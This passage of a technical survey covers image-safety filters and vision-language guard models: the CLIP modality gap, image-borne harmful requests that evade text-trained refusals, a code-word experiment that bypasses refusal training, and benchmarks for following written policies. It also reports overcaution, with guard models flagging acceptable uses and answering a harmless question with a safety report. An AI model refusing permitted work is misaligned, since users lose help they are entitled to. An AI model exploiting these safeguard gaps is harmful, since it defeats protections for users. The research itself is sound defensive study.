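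Comparing several descriptions is less reliable, because g · t, the gap's effect on similarity, can differ from one description to another. Suppose an image's perfect caption has a similarity of 0.60 to an unsafe description and 0.58 to a safe one. With the similarities multiplied by 100, the softmax gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.88. If the gap lowers the first similarity by 0.34 and the second by 0.30, the image's own similarities are 0.26 and 0.28, and the probability of "unsafe" falls to 0.12.

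Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026), in *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, found this kind of bias when they shifted CLIP's image and text embeddings towards each other. On ten image-classification datasets, they used g · t to predict which class descriptions the shift would favour. The rank correlation between their prediction and the number of images each class gained averaged 0.80 and was positive on every dataset.

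The size of the gap also affects how CLIP labels people. Liang and colleagues gave CLIP portraits and a list of labels that included "thief", "criminal" and several animals. Widening the gap from 0.82 to 0.97 reduced the share of portraits whose top label was offensive in every racial group, for example from 6.3% to 5.2% for Middle Eastern faces.

A builder can avoid much of this problem by using labelled images to set a separate threshold for each description. The builder then doesn't need to estimate the gap, because the scores of those images already include its effect.

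### When the ranking fails too

A constant shift explains only part of the low similarity between pictures and captions. In the version of CLIP that Mager and colleagues trained, the gap was 0.88. With a constant shift of that size, a picture and a perfect caption would have a similarity of 1 − 0.88²/2, or about 0.61, but the actual average similarity was about 0.31. The rest of the difference can vary from picture to picture, so it can change how the pictures rank by similarity to a caption.

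Incomplete captions are one likely source of this variation. Suppose a photograph shows twenty people at a barbecue, one of whom has a small swastika tattoo. Its caption online would probably mention the friends or the barbecue, not the tattoo. Training an image encoder on millions of such pairs does little to make it give weight to details like the tattoo. The photograph might score 0.17 against "a swastika tattoo", while a close-up of a harmless geometric tattoo might score 0.23. Any threshold low enough to flag the photograph would then also flag the harmless tattoo.

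Schrodi and colleagues showed how captions can produce such a bias. They trained five models on the digit pictures and, for each model, chose a different feature, such as colour or thickness, that every caption mentioned. Each model's vectors became most sensitive to that feature. How often a word appears overall matters less than how consistently captions mention the feature. In a large collection of internet captions, attribute words are more common than object words, but a caption is more likely to name the main object in its picture than any particular attribute.

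However, among the existing models in the study, those with less bias towards objects were not clearly better at recognising attributes. Models that recognised objects better also tended to recognise attributes better. A stronger encoder may therefore capture more small details even if its bias remains.

They also compared how classes are arranged in the two regions. For each class, they ranked the other classes by closeness, once using image vectors and once using text vectors. On their measure of disagreement, 0 means identical rankings, and two random rankings would average about 0.5. CLIP scored 0.34 on a set of ten classes and about 0.5 on sets of a hundred. So even if "toy gun" is the closest harmless phrase to "gun", pictures of toy guns may not be the harmless pictures closest to pictures of guns.

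### Closing the gap after training

The gap looks like a constant shift, so an obvious remedy is to subtract it. Yi and colleagues tried this on CLIP, along with two other corrections, one that removes the dimensions in which images and texts differ most and one that keeps only a subspace that both share. The table gives accuracy on three standard image classification tests.

| Correction | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
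|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 65.2% | 63.3% |
| Subtracting the shift | 81.0% | 54.5% | 60.4% |
| Removing dimensions | 14.9% | 6.4% | 49.5% |
| Keeping the shared subspace | 86.4% | 64.5% | 62.5% |

None of the corrections improved accuracy. On CIFAR-100, subtracting the shift reduced the angle between the average image and the average text from 74° to 31° but lowered accuracy by almost 11 percentage points.

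Smaller adjustments can help slightly. Liang and colleagues gained 2.4 points on a test with satellite images by narrowing the gap and 0.7 points on CIFAR-10 by widening it. On Hateful Memes, which tests whether a picture and its caption are hateful together, the best adjustment raised the score only from 58.0% to 58.1%. Sato and colleagues likewise found that accuracy first rose and then fell as they narrowed the gap.

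Chowers and colleagues report a better result from moving one group towards the average of the other. Accuracy stayed the same, and disturbing the vectors or rewording the descriptions changed the models' answers less often. This stability could be useful in a filter, because rewording the descriptions alone can reduce the accuracy of CLIP-like models by more than 6%. The researchers' theory assumes that the shift between the groups is at right angles to the differences within each group. Where that is only roughly true, subtracting the shift can favour some descriptions over others, which may explain the losses in the other experiments.

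Changing the training can also narrow the gap, but it can lower accuracy. Mager and colleagues reduced the gap from 0.88 to 0.02 by raising the temperature, but ImageNet accuracy fell from 51.9% to 15.5%. When they instead mixed a few image-image and text-text comparisons into the loss, the gap fell to 0.12 and accuracy rose to 54.0%. Fahim and colleagues narrowed the gap and slightly improved average accuracy by adding terms that spread the vectors out and pull matching pairs together.

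The size of the gap is a poor guide to a model's quality. Schrodi and colleagues compared 98 models and found that those with wider gaps tended to do slightly better, probably because of other differences such as model size. In *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026), the gap generally shrank as the encoders grew, but accuracy did not improve correspondingly. A builder choosing between encoders will learn more from testing them on labelled images of the forbidden content than from comparing their gaps.

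### Does a wider gap make vision-language models less safe?

Two studies from 2025 link a similar gap to harmful answers from vision-language models. These models usually have an image encoder, a language model and an adapter that converts the encoder's output into vectors the language model can process. Many guard models have the same structure, but both studies measured whether a model answered harmful requests, not whether it would label images correctly if used as a filter.

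*VLM-GUARD* (2025) tested LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model, on 100 harmful instructions. The model gave harmful answers to 15% of them as plain text and to 34% when a blank image accompanied them. The model's internal vectors for harmful and harmless requests were also harder to tell apart with the blank image.

To build the proposed defence, the researchers compared the language model's internal vectors for pairs of harmful and harmless text questions and calculated the direction in which they differ. When a new request's vectors lean towards the harmful side, the defence pushes them further that way, which makes a refusal more likely. The rate of harmful answers fell to 4% without an image and 6% with a blank one. The researchers attribute the original problem to the gap between image and text, but they did not measure the gap or change it separately. The defence also helped with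 plain text, where there is no such gap, so its success is weak evidence that the gap is the cause.

In *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap*, Yang, Stice and colleagues (2025) measured the gap between image and text vectors by comparing their distributions across the layers of the language model. They then tested each model on 750 harmful requests with related images. Models with a wider gap gave more unsafe answers (correlation 0.71). The correlation was 0.78 when the gap was measured before the final stage of training.

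The comparison covered only about five models, which also differed in size and training data. With five models, a correlation of 0.71 or stronger in either direction would arise by chance nearly one time in five.

The training experiment is better evidence because it compares versions of the same model. ReGap, the training method, penalizes the distance between image and text vectors while the adapter learns to connect the two. It uses no safety examples. The table shows the average rate of unsafe answers. MiniGPT-4 was tested on only three of the seven test sets because it couldn't follow the instructions in the others.

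| Model | Without ReGap | With ReGap |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 50.4% | 44.8% |
| ShareGPT4V | 39.5% | 30.6% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 54.4% | 30.1% |

The language model inside LLaVA-1.5 gave unsafe answers to 12.4% of the requests when they were presented as plain text. Adding images raised the rate by 38 percentage points, and ReGap removed 5.6 of those points, or about 15% of the increase. ReGap lowered the rate from 68.3% to 52.0% on harmful requests with related photographs, but only from 59.0% to 58.8% on a test where the harmful request is written in the image.

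LLaVA-1.5's average score on ordinary tasks fell slightly, from 49.6 to 48.5. The penalty may have changed what the adapter passes on about an image as well as where its vectors lie, so the improvement in safety may not come entirely from the smaller gap. Still, the rate fell in all three models, so the gap, or something closely tied to it, probably contributes to the problem.

Newer models don't all react to images in the same way. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) tested ten of them on harmful requests with a harmful image, a blank image or no image. Five refused more than 90% of the requests in every condition. Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 90.7% without an image but 76.9% with a harmful one. Adding any image raised Qwen3-VL-2B's refusal rate from 85.6% to between 88% and 99%.

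*The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) found that unrelated images changed how readily models refused, even when the models were told to ignore them. The size of the effect depended on file properties unrelated to the request. The average distance between image and text vectors does not by itself explain why those properties matter, or why an image makes one model refuse less and another refuse more.

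## Recognising content in an image without judging it unsafe

A guard model has to both recognise what an image shows and apply the written standard to it. A model may identify a swastika correctly and still answer that the picture is fine for social media.

One sign of this failure is the judgement gap, the difference between how often a model calls a concept unsafe when a question names it and how often it does so when an image shows it. The gap is measured from the model's answers, unlike the embedding gap, which is a distance between vectors.

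### Separate tests for seeing and judging

In *Bridging the Gap in Vision Language Models in Identifying Unsafe Concepts*, Qu, Backes and Zhang (2025) tested the two abilities separately. They took the written definitions in UnsafeBench, the labelled collection described earlier, and split them into 75 concepts in nine categories, such as "Confederate flag", "cyberbullying" and "knife attacks". For each concept, they used CLIP to retrieve the 50 closest images that UnsafeBench labels unsafe. Three experts then checked whether each image clearly showed its concept and accepted 1,567 of the 3,750. The accepted images form the UnsafeConcepts dataset.

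In the multiple-choice perception test, the model receives an image and four concepts and has to pick the one the image shows. The three wrong options come from other categories of harm. Five of the eight models (LLaVA-7B, LLaVA-13B, InternLM, CogVLM and OpenAI's GPT-4V) scored between 0.90 and 0.97, where 1 means every answer is correct. Qwen2-VL and two sizes of InstructBLIP scored 0.45 to 0.61, and often picked an option at random or gave none.

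The judgement test consists of five questions about each image, such as whether it is safe to view on social media. In the text version, each question names the concept ("If an image shows knife attacks...") and is paired with a blank image. The share of answers that called the concept unsafe ranged from 0.14 to 0.70 for images and from 0.81 to 0.95 for text.

### What happens when the question states a use

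LLaVA-7B, the smaller version of LLaVA-1.5, scored 0.93 on perception. It classified 37% of the images as unsafe, compared with 95% of the concepts named in text, a judgement gap of 0.57.

Qu and colleagues then repeated the test on three models, adding a specific use to the question. ChatGPT wrote one risky use and one acceptable use for each concept. For the Confederate flag, the acceptable use was a historical documentary about extremist movements and their symbols. The table shows how often each model answered "unsafe". For acceptable uses, that answer is a mistake, so the figures are 100% minus the published accuracy.

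| Model and form of the concept | No use stated | Risky use | Acceptable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B, image | 37.3% | 95.0% | 73.8% |
| LLaVA-7B, text | 94.5% | 100% | 93.5% |
| InternLM, image | 42.4% | 90.8% | 60.1% |
| InternLM, text | 93.0% | 100% | 60.9% |
| InstructBLIP-7B, image | 52.1% | 88.3% | 66.6% |
| InstructBLIP-7B, text | 85.2% | 98.1% | 67.3% |

When the question stated a risky use, LLaVA-7B's gap fell from 0.57 to 0.05. The wording of the question probably accounts for much of this improvement, so the result doesn't show that the model had already recognised the hazard and needed only a reason to apply its standard. Stating an acceptable use also raised the share of images LLaVA-7B called unsafe, from 37% to 74%. If the model had been judging each image in light of its use, it should have called fewer images unsafe. A phrase like "extremist movements" suggests danger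 even in a question about a documentary.

The last two columns also make the text scores look less impressive. With the concept named in text, LLaVA-7B called 100% of the risky uses and 93.5% of the acceptable uses unsafe, a difference of 6.5 percentage points. With images, the difference was 21 points. By this measure, the model distinguished risky from acceptable uses better with images, though poorly in both cases. People may also disagree with ChatGPT about which uses are acceptable.

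### How much of the gap comes from the test

Naming a concept gives the model information that a picture may not. The phrase "harassment in the workplace" states what is happening, but a photograph of two people at a desk could show harassment or an ordinary meeting. The experts who checked the images also knew which concept to look for. GPT-4V called images of workplace harassment safe more often than images of any other concept, and workplace harassment was among LLaVA-7B's ten most frequent misses.

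Qu and colleagues included the perception test to rule out failures of recognition, but the test gives the model the correct name as one of four options. The wrong options come from other categories, so a rough idea of the picture is often enough to choose correctly. In one of their examples, LLaVA-7B calls a picture of the Confederate flag safe because it mistakes the flag for the national flag of the United States. This counts as a wrong judgement, although the model actually failed to recognise the flag. The same model could easily pick "Confederate flag" from a list whose other options were a robbery, an injury and a sex toy.

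In other cases the model describes the wrong part of the picture. One image of cyberbullying contains the words "You Loser", but LLaVA-7B's answer mentions only the person and the laptop. The researchers suggest that unsafe images are too rare in the training data for models to learn much about them. They cite an earlier study that estimated that 3% to 6% of images in public image-text datasets were unsafe.

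Some of the labels are also debatable. The list of unsafe concepts includes "Smoking cessation", "The Illuminati" and "The Flat Earth Theory". Conspiracy theories and smoking cessation account for just over half of the 290 misses in LLaVA-7B's top ten. A picture of someone giving up cigarettes is arguably safe for social media, so at least some of the answers counted as misses may be right.

Refusals affect the two tests differently. In the perception test, 33.4% of all answers contained no usable choice, mainly because the models refused, and the researchers left these out of the score. They checked that the missing answers were spread evenly over the four positions of the correct option, but this doesn't show whether the models refused the images they found hardest to recognise. If a model answers two thirds of the questions and gets 93% of those right, its true score on all the images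 could be anywhere from 62% to 95%.

In the judgement test, by contrast, a refusal counts as "unsafe". This makes some sense for a filter, which can treat a refusal as a flag, but a model could get a perfect score by refusing every question. The image scores may therefore be too high for models that refuse often.

A model that called everything unsafe would get a perfect score on the main test, because the test contains no harmless items. The researchers added harmless photographs when they tested their repair, and the original LLaVA-7B correctly called 96% of them safe, so it was not flagging every picture. They did not add harmless concepts in text, where the answers about acceptable uses suggest that overreaction is a bigger problem than with images.

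The judgement gap of 0.57 therefore includes failures to recognise the content, disputed labels and overreaction to alarming words, as well as real failures to apply a standard to content the model has recognised. The study shows that a high perception score does not make a model a good filter, but we can't work out from it how much each of these causes contributes to the gap.

### Training the model on its own verdicts

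Qu and colleagues tried to repair LLaVA-7B with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers instead of giving it answers to copy. They chose this method partly because GPT-4V, an obvious source of example answers, often refused to discuss the images.

The model first answers a question about an image whose correct label is known. A small text classifier reads the answer and determines whether it means "safe" or "unsafe". The reward is higher when this matches the label, and training then adjusts the model to make well-rewarded answers more likely. In simplified form, training maximises

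correctness + length bonus + variety bonus − drift penalty

The length bonus discourages the model from earning its reward by answering only "No". The variety bonus encourages varied answers, and the drift penalty keeps the model close to the original so that it doesn't lose its other skills. The algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

The researchers compared PPO with two common alternatives. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to copy a fixed answer template containing the right verdict and the name of the concept. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to prefer the right version of the template to the wrong one. SMID, in the fourth column, is a collection of morally positive and negative images that the researchers did not use in training.

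| Training | Harmless images called safe | Unsafe images called unsafe | Accuracy on SMID | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 51.0% | 67.4% | 0.708 |
| Supervised | 98.0% | 97.4% | 63.0% | 0.558 |
| DPO | 98.3% | 31.3% | 58.6% | 0.656 |
| PPO | 92.2% | 88.4% | 71.8% | 0.687 |

Supervised fine-tuning gave the best verdicts on images from the same collection. The fine-tuned model explained little in its answers, which matters less for a filter than for a chatbot. But its accuracy on SMID fell below the untrained model's, which suggests that it had learned the particular dataset and not a general standard. PPO raised recall from 51% to 88% and improved on SMID by only 4.4 points. It also roughly doubled the false positive rate, from 3.8% to 7.8%.

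The harmless pictures came from ImageNet, which consists mostly of everyday objects and animals. A model can tell a swastika from a teapot without learning what makes an image harmful, so the false positive rate is likely to be higher on harmless pictures that resemble harmful ones. *ContraSafe-VL* (2026) provides training data that addresses this weakness. Its 53,101 examples include 10,115 pairs with the same text but different images and different correct safety labels, so a model can't label both halves of a pair correctly from the text alone.

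### Newer models and closer comparisons

To test whether the extra information in text explains the gap, researchers can have a model describe an image and then judge its own description. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to moral dilemmas. Each model received a dilemma as a short text, as a picture, and as the model's own caption of the picture.

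One experiment varied the ratio of lives saved to lives sacrificed. As the ratio rose from 1:10 to 10:1, the probability that LLaMA-3.2-90B chose to act rose from about 0.1 to 0.6 in text, but stayed between 0.30 and 0.35 with the picture. Most models responded to captions much as they did to text, so the loss of detail in a picture does not explain the change. Gemini-2.5-flash often refused to answer when given text or captions, but almost never when given pictures.

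This is good evidence that the form of the input can change a judgement even when the model can extract the relevant facts. However, choosing whom to save is quite different from applying a content policy, and the pictures also contained the written dilemma. The effect also varied between models. Gemini-2.5-flash was more consistent than the others in several experiments, and Qwen3-VL-32B was more consistent than the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B.

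*Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese* (Noe, Suzuki and colleagues, 2026) compares questions that name a hazard with questions that refer to it only through an image. In one example, a user attaches a picture of a banknote and plans to print a million of "these". The matching text question names the banknotes. Native Japanese speakers rated the answers of five models, including GPT-5, Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen3-VL.

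Averaged over the models and two kinds of question, about 11% of answers were unsafe both with and without the image. The share of safe and useful answers fell from about 67% to 48% when the image replaced the name. The open models in particular tended to give short, uninformative replies. Counting only unsafe answers would not have revealed most of this decline.

Noe and colleagues also rated recognition separately from safety. The models clearly misread the image in 38 answers, of which 25 were safe but useless, nine were unsafe, and four were safe and useful. The published rates imply about 40 unsafe answers in total. In roughly three quarters of these, the model had not clearly misread the image, so better recognition alone would not have prevented them.

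They then used two models to judge the answers, as guard models do. Gemini-3-Flash found 28% of the unsafe answers from the text alone and 32% when it also had the image. With a reference answer written by a person, these figures rose to 51% and 48%. Explaining the hazard in words thus helped it much more than adding the image did. GPT-4o's recall rose even more with a reference answer, but it also began to mark short, safe answers as unsafe.

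Other comparisons find a clearer loss of safety with images. *CSR-Bench* (2026) gave five open models equivalent questions with and without an image. Four scored 8.6 to 13.8 points lower on safety with the image, while MiniCPM-4.5 scored 4.7 points higher. These tests and Noe's rate a model's answers to users, not its verdicts as a filter, so their results are not directly comparable with the 0.57 for LLaVA-7B. They suggest, however, that the effect of replacing words with an image now depends heavily on the model.

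Commercial image editors still react more strongly to words than to pictures. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (2026) combined safe and unsafe images with neutral and harmful editing instructions. When the instruction was harmful, Gemini allowed 13.1% of edits to safe images and 12.7% of edits to unsafe ones, while GPT allowed 18.5% and 18.3%. Both editors refused most of these requests because of their wording, so the image could make little difference. Neutral instructions are a fairer test of whether the editors respond to pictures. With these, an unsafe image lowered the share of allowed edits by 13.6 percentage points for Gemini and 15.7 for GPT, so both editors took some account of the image. The effect was strongest for sexual content.

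### Whether the standard is missing or poorly connected

A model that never learned to judge whether images are safe needs new training. A smaller correction might be enough if the model already has a usable safety standard for text but images fail to activate it.

*Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) supports the second explanation. In the layers where a language model begins to refuse harmful text, the internal vectors for an image and its matching text were much less similar than their CLIP score would suggest. Adding the text's vectors to the image's made the models considerably safer with toxic images. But the added vectors also give the model the description of the hazard, so the experiment has the same weakness as a comparison with named concepts.

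*Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) avoids that problem. As in the *VLM-GUARD* defence, the researchers used text alone to find a direction linked to refusal, then shifted the model's internal vectors in that direction for images and videos. This improved safety at least as much as methods that retrain the model, without any multimodal safety examples. At first it also made models refuse harmless inputs, but re-centring the vectors to correct for the difference between text and images removed most of these refusals. This makes it likely that the model already has at least part of the standard and that images activate it unreliably.

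### Blocking a word without removing the picture

Similarly, a model that generates images may refuse a request that names something forbidden but still be able to draw it. *Modal Aphasia* (Aerni, Swanson and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Janus-Pro, an open model that produces both text and images, using pictures of feet as a harmless stand-in for forbidden content.

They first trained the model to draw feet in response to "secondary balance units", an expression with fewer than ten results on Google. They then used only text to train it to refuse 110 requests for feet, some deliberately misspelled, and to accept 110 harmless requests. They left the rare expression out of this second stage, just as a developer would not mention a code word used only on an obscure forum.

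The researchers repeated the procedure three times. On average, the models refused 89% of requests that used the ordinary word and 24% of those that used the rare expression. Two of the three never refused the rare expression, so the third must have refused it about 72% of the time. None of the models refused the harmless requests. When the researchers removed the option to refuse, the models could still draw recognisable feet, so the training had changed which requests they accepted without removing the ability.

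The experiment shows that this can happen, but not how often. The researchers planted the association themselves, in one fairly small model, and the refusal training was much less extensive than a commercial developer's would be. The 24% is also a very rough average, because the three runs gave such different results.

The experiment also does not establish that the difference between text and images is the cause. A model that produces only text might also fail to apply its refusal training to a code word it had never been taught to refuse. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have to check whether the model could say in words what "secondary balance units" are. If it could and still drew them, the narrow refusal training would be the more likely cause.

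Aerni and colleagues' other experiments give better evidence of a split between images and text. They trained Janus-Pro and a second model to draw 600 invented people from their names. The models drew each person's hair, eyes and accessories with high accuracy, but did little better than guessing on multiple-choice questions about the same features. ChatGPT-5 showed a similar split with nine famous film posters. Its drawings from memory failed 6% of the points on a checklist, while its written descriptions failed 45%. The researchers call this modal aphasia, after the loss of language in people with brain damage.

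Removing knowledge from a model may also be harder with images than with text. *Words Before Pixels* (2026) tested unlearning, which trains a model to lose specific abilities or knowledge, on unsafe examples converted to either text or images alone. The text versions were generally easier to unlearn.

A filter on the finished picture could catch the feet whatever expression the user typed, but the generator itself may be a poor filter. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *UniSAFE*, asked models that produce both text and images whether their own outputs were unsafe. Most of the leading models' answers matched those of outside judge models only about 60% of the time. GPT-5 produced the least harmful output but was also weak at recognising the harmful output it did produce.

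## Whether the verdict on an image changes when the written policy changes

An outdoor shop advertises a hunting rifle with a photograph and a price. A filter should pass the advertisement on a general social network whose policy permits pictures of weapons, and block it on a school website whose policy bans them. The picture is the same in both cases, so only the wording of the policy can justify the different verdicts.

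A test with only one policy can't show whether a model uses the policy's wording. Suppose a school's policy prohibits a product photograph of a rifle and a social network's policy allows it. A model that has learned to treat every gun as harmful will correctly block the photograph under the school's policy, but will also block it under the social network's. A model that treats every product photograph as harmless will wrongly allow it under the school's policy. Only a model that applies the policy it receives will get both verdicts right.

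### Five policies for the same pictures

Piao and colleagues built SafeEditBench to test models under five policies. They took unsafe images from an existing test set and used Nano Banana, Google's image editor, to change only the harmful part, for example by turning a weapon into a camera. This gave 62 pairs of nearly identical pictures, which people labelled under each policy.

Google's language model Gemini wrote the policies, which run from L1 (most permissive) to L5 (strictest). None of the pictures breaks L1. L2 bans hate propaganda and gratuitous gore but allows a gun in a museum exhibit. L3 resembles the rules of a large commercial platform, and L4 those of an authoritarian state. L5 is a religious code that forbids kissing, tight clothing and nude statues, and 59% of the pictures break it. Ordinary ideas of harm don't reliably give the right verdict under a policy like L5, so a model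 has to use the policy's text.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on one policy at a time and tested it on all five. They compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. The table gives F1 scores, except under L1, where it gives accuracy because no pictures are unsafe.

| Training | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5% | 20.6% | 37.4% | 70.9% | 70.3% |
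| Supervised, L1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reinforcement, L1 | 50.0% | 20.6% | 35.0% | 71.0% | 65.7% |
| Supervised, L4 | 62.7% | 14.6% | 41.0% | 73.7% | 58.4% |
| Reinforcement, L4 | 43.2% | 19.2% | 38.6% | 75.2% | 73.6% |
| Supervised, L5 | 40.7% | 19.2% | 41.0% | 73.0% | 84.4% |
| Reinforcement, L5 | 42.4% | 18.4% | 37.8% | 71.6% | 72.9% |

After supervised training on L1, the model called every picture safe under every policy, presumably because nearly all its training examples had that label. Training on L5, a fairer test, raised the L5 score by 14 percentage points, lowered accuracy under L1 by 7, and changed the other scores by less than 4. Piao and colleagues conclude that existing guard models can't generalise across policies, but the losses were fairly small except after training on L1.

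Reinforcement learning caused less damage, perhaps partly because it changed the model less. After training on L1, the model still classified half of the pictures as unsafe under that policy.

The high scores under L5 are also less impressive than they look, because 59% of the pictures are unsafe and a filter that flags everything would have an F1 of about 74%. Only the model with supervised training on L5 scored higher.

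The paper also introduces a training method, SafeGuard-VL, which first trains a model to describe the harmful details in about 100,000 images, then uses reinforcement learning to teach it to give verdicts under a stated policy. On UnsafeBench, with OpenAI's content policy as the prompt, F1 rose from 41.7% to 72.2% with both stages and to 62.4% with reinforcement learning alone. On SafeEditBench, however, the model trained with reinforcement learning alone scored 45.6% overall, below the untrained model's 48.7%. Training on edited pairs of pictures raised the score to 49.4%, but the test has too few pictures for this to be a clear improvement over the untrained model. The method made the model much better at applying a conventional policy but apparently not at adapting to different ones.

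Specialised training can make a model worse at following instructions. QwenGuard-7B, a guard model trained on a fixed set of categories, scored 84.6% on its developers' test and 32.8% on SafeEditBench. It called an antique revolver in a museum-like display unsafe under L2, despite the exception for museums. When asked how many cars were approaching in a street scene, it replied with a safety report.

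### Scoring pairs of verdicts

PolicyShiftBench, the test by Song and colleagues, directly measures whether verdicts change when they should. It has 28 policies in seven categories: nudity, violence, regulated goods, brands and copyright, cultural and religious sensitivity, privacy, and text in images. The policies suit different settings, such as a school, a news archive or a game shop. The 2,000 test items use 265 images, and all but three are acceptable in some items and forbidden in others.

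Three vision-language models answered yes-or-no questions about each picture, such as whether it shows a real modern weapon. They agreed on 97.5% of the answers, and a majority vote settled the rest. A program then labeled the items by applying each policy to those answers as a logical rule. The school policy blocks any picture with a real modern weapon, while the social media policy has no such rule, so the program labels the rifle advertisement differently under each. If all three models misread a picture, the label may be wrong. People who took the test without seeing the labels matched 88% of them in one half of the test and 90% in the other.

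The main measure is the Policy Shift Score (PSS). Two items form a flip pair if they have the same image and the same category of harm but opposite correct verdicts. For image x and category c,

s(x, c) = flip pairs with both verdicts correct / all flip pairs

PSS is the average of s(x, c) over every combination of image and category that has at least one flip pair.

Suppose a model judges the rifle advertisement under three policies. The social network and an adults-only platform allow it, and the school forbids it. The school's policy therefore forms a flip pair with each of the other two. A model that always blocks the picture scores 0. A model that allows it for the social network but blocks it for the other two gets one pair right and scores 0.5. Guessing at random would score 0.25 on average, because both guesses in a pair have to be right.

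| Model | F1 | PSS |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 19.6% | 1.6% |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 59.2% | 3.2% |
| SafeGuard-VL, reinforcement learning only | 51.0% | 4.0% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 36.1% | 4.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20.6% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 49.4% | 27.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.8% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8% | 45.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.6% | 50.6% |
| PolicyShiftGuard-3B | 66.7% | 64.8% |
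| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 76.9% | 72.1% |

The first four models are guard models, and all score far below random guessing on PSS. Their accuracy is close to 50%, which a model would get by giving the same verdict to both halves of each pair. SafeGuard-VL scores slightly below Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model it started from, as it did on SafeEditBench.

Larger models follow the policy better, and so do models that reason before answering. Reasoning raised the PSS of Qwen3.5-35B from 18.6% to 29.8%. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash did much better than the existing guard models but still failed about half of the flip pairs.

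One privacy policy, written for a service that verifies people's identity, reverses the usual rule and allows only pictures that contain an identity document or bank card. A holiday photograph would therefore be blocked. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave the right verdict on only 4.7% of the privacy items in the half of the test that uses this policy. That is much worse than guessing, so the model was probably still applying the usual rule.

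### Training a model to follow the wording

Song and colleagues trained PolicyShiftGuard in two stages, starting from Qwen2.5-VL. In the first stage, they used 3,000 examples to train the model to read seven policies, one per category, and give a short verdict. They shuffled the order and numbering of the policies so that the model couldn't learn, say, that the second policy always forbids weapons.

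The second stage used 1,908 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair had the same image, but one contained a policy that blocks it and the other a policy that allows it. Besides rewarding correct answers, training reduced this error:

L = max(0, m − [s(block) − s(allow)])

Here s is the model's raw score for answering "unsafe" under each policy, and m is the margin by which the score under the blocking policy should exceed the other. With a margin of 1 and scores of 2.0 and 1.8, the error is 0.8, and it falls to zero once the gap is at least 1. A model that ignores the policy gives both prompts the same score, so it can't reduce this error.

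The extra examples helped only with the pair term. The second stage lowered the 7B model's F1 from 72.9% to 59.2% without the term and raised it to 76.9% with it.

Half of the test uses policies from the first stage of training, and the other half uses 12 policies the model had never received. The second stage raised PolicyShiftGuard-7B's PSS from 57.5% to 70.4% on the new policies, but PSS fell from 83.1% to 73.8% on the ones from the first stage. The 3B model did not improve on the new policies. Gemini 3 Flash had a higher F1 than PolicyShiftGuard-7B on the new policies (74.2% compared with 67.0%) but a lower PSS.

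The unfamiliar policies still have the same format as the training policies and refer to the same visible features. SafeEditBench is a more independent check, since its policies come from a different team and are written differently. PolicyShiftGuard-7B scored 61.7% there, 13 points above the model it started from. It didn't get this result by flagging everything, which would score zero under L1. This is good evidence that training on opposite verdicts teaches a model to use the policy text.

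Adding a category is an easier policy change, because the model doesn't have to allow anything it would normally block. *SafeVision* (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested its guard model on eight added categories, including alcohol, gambling and cults. Each model received a definition of the category and four written examples. SafeVision-8B performed about as well as general-purpose models such as GPT-4o, and much better than the guard models LlavaGuard and Llama Guard 3.

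However, the categories "guns" and "cocaine" were not entirely new, because they overlap with "weapons and substance abuse", which SafeVision had learned in training. The smaller SafeVision-2B tended to keep using its trained categories even when the prompt defined new ones. The 8B model's performance declined when it received more than four examples.

### Policies with thousands of words

The policies in PolicyShiftBench are short paragraphs that list what to block and what to allow. Song and colleagues acknowledge that these policies don't represent long ones or ones written like legal documents. *CoPE* (2025) presents a small model for labelling text under a written policy. It explains that real policies grow because platforms add rules for increasingly unusual cases, so that different reviewers reach the same verdict with little personal judgement.

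Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, counted 3,014 words in Bluesky's policy, 9,412 in X's, 10,643 in TikTok's and 26,298 in Meta's. A model that applies a one-paragraph policy correctly may overlook an exception in policies this long.

In one study, several models judged 4,000 Bluesky posts, many with images, using versions of the policy that differed in length. The shortest version had 242 words and only described the categories. Adding 1,198 words of detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved how often models flagged posts and raised F1 by up to 25%. Most of the benefit came from fewer false alarms, so the models were making some use of the exceptions. With the full policy, Gemini 3.5 reached an F1 of 0.60 on 1,000 randomly chosen posts, compared with 0.22 for Bluesky's own moderation system. Only 27 of those posts were unsafe, though,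 so the scores depend heavily on a few examples.

Llama Guard was again an exception. Its F1 was 0.14, compared with 0.44 for the general model it was built from, and it still scored lower than that model when given the full policy.

The researchers also asked two models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, to cite the rules behind their verdicts on posts that Bluesky had moderated. Neither model ever cited 40% of the 177 rules. Some of these rules may not have applied to any of the posts, and a model's citations don't necessarily show what determined its verdict. When the models disagreed about whether a post was rude, Gemma 4 more often cited the definition of rudeness, while Qwen3.5 more often cited the exceptions to it. Two models can thus reach opposite verdicts under the same policy by weighting different parts of it.

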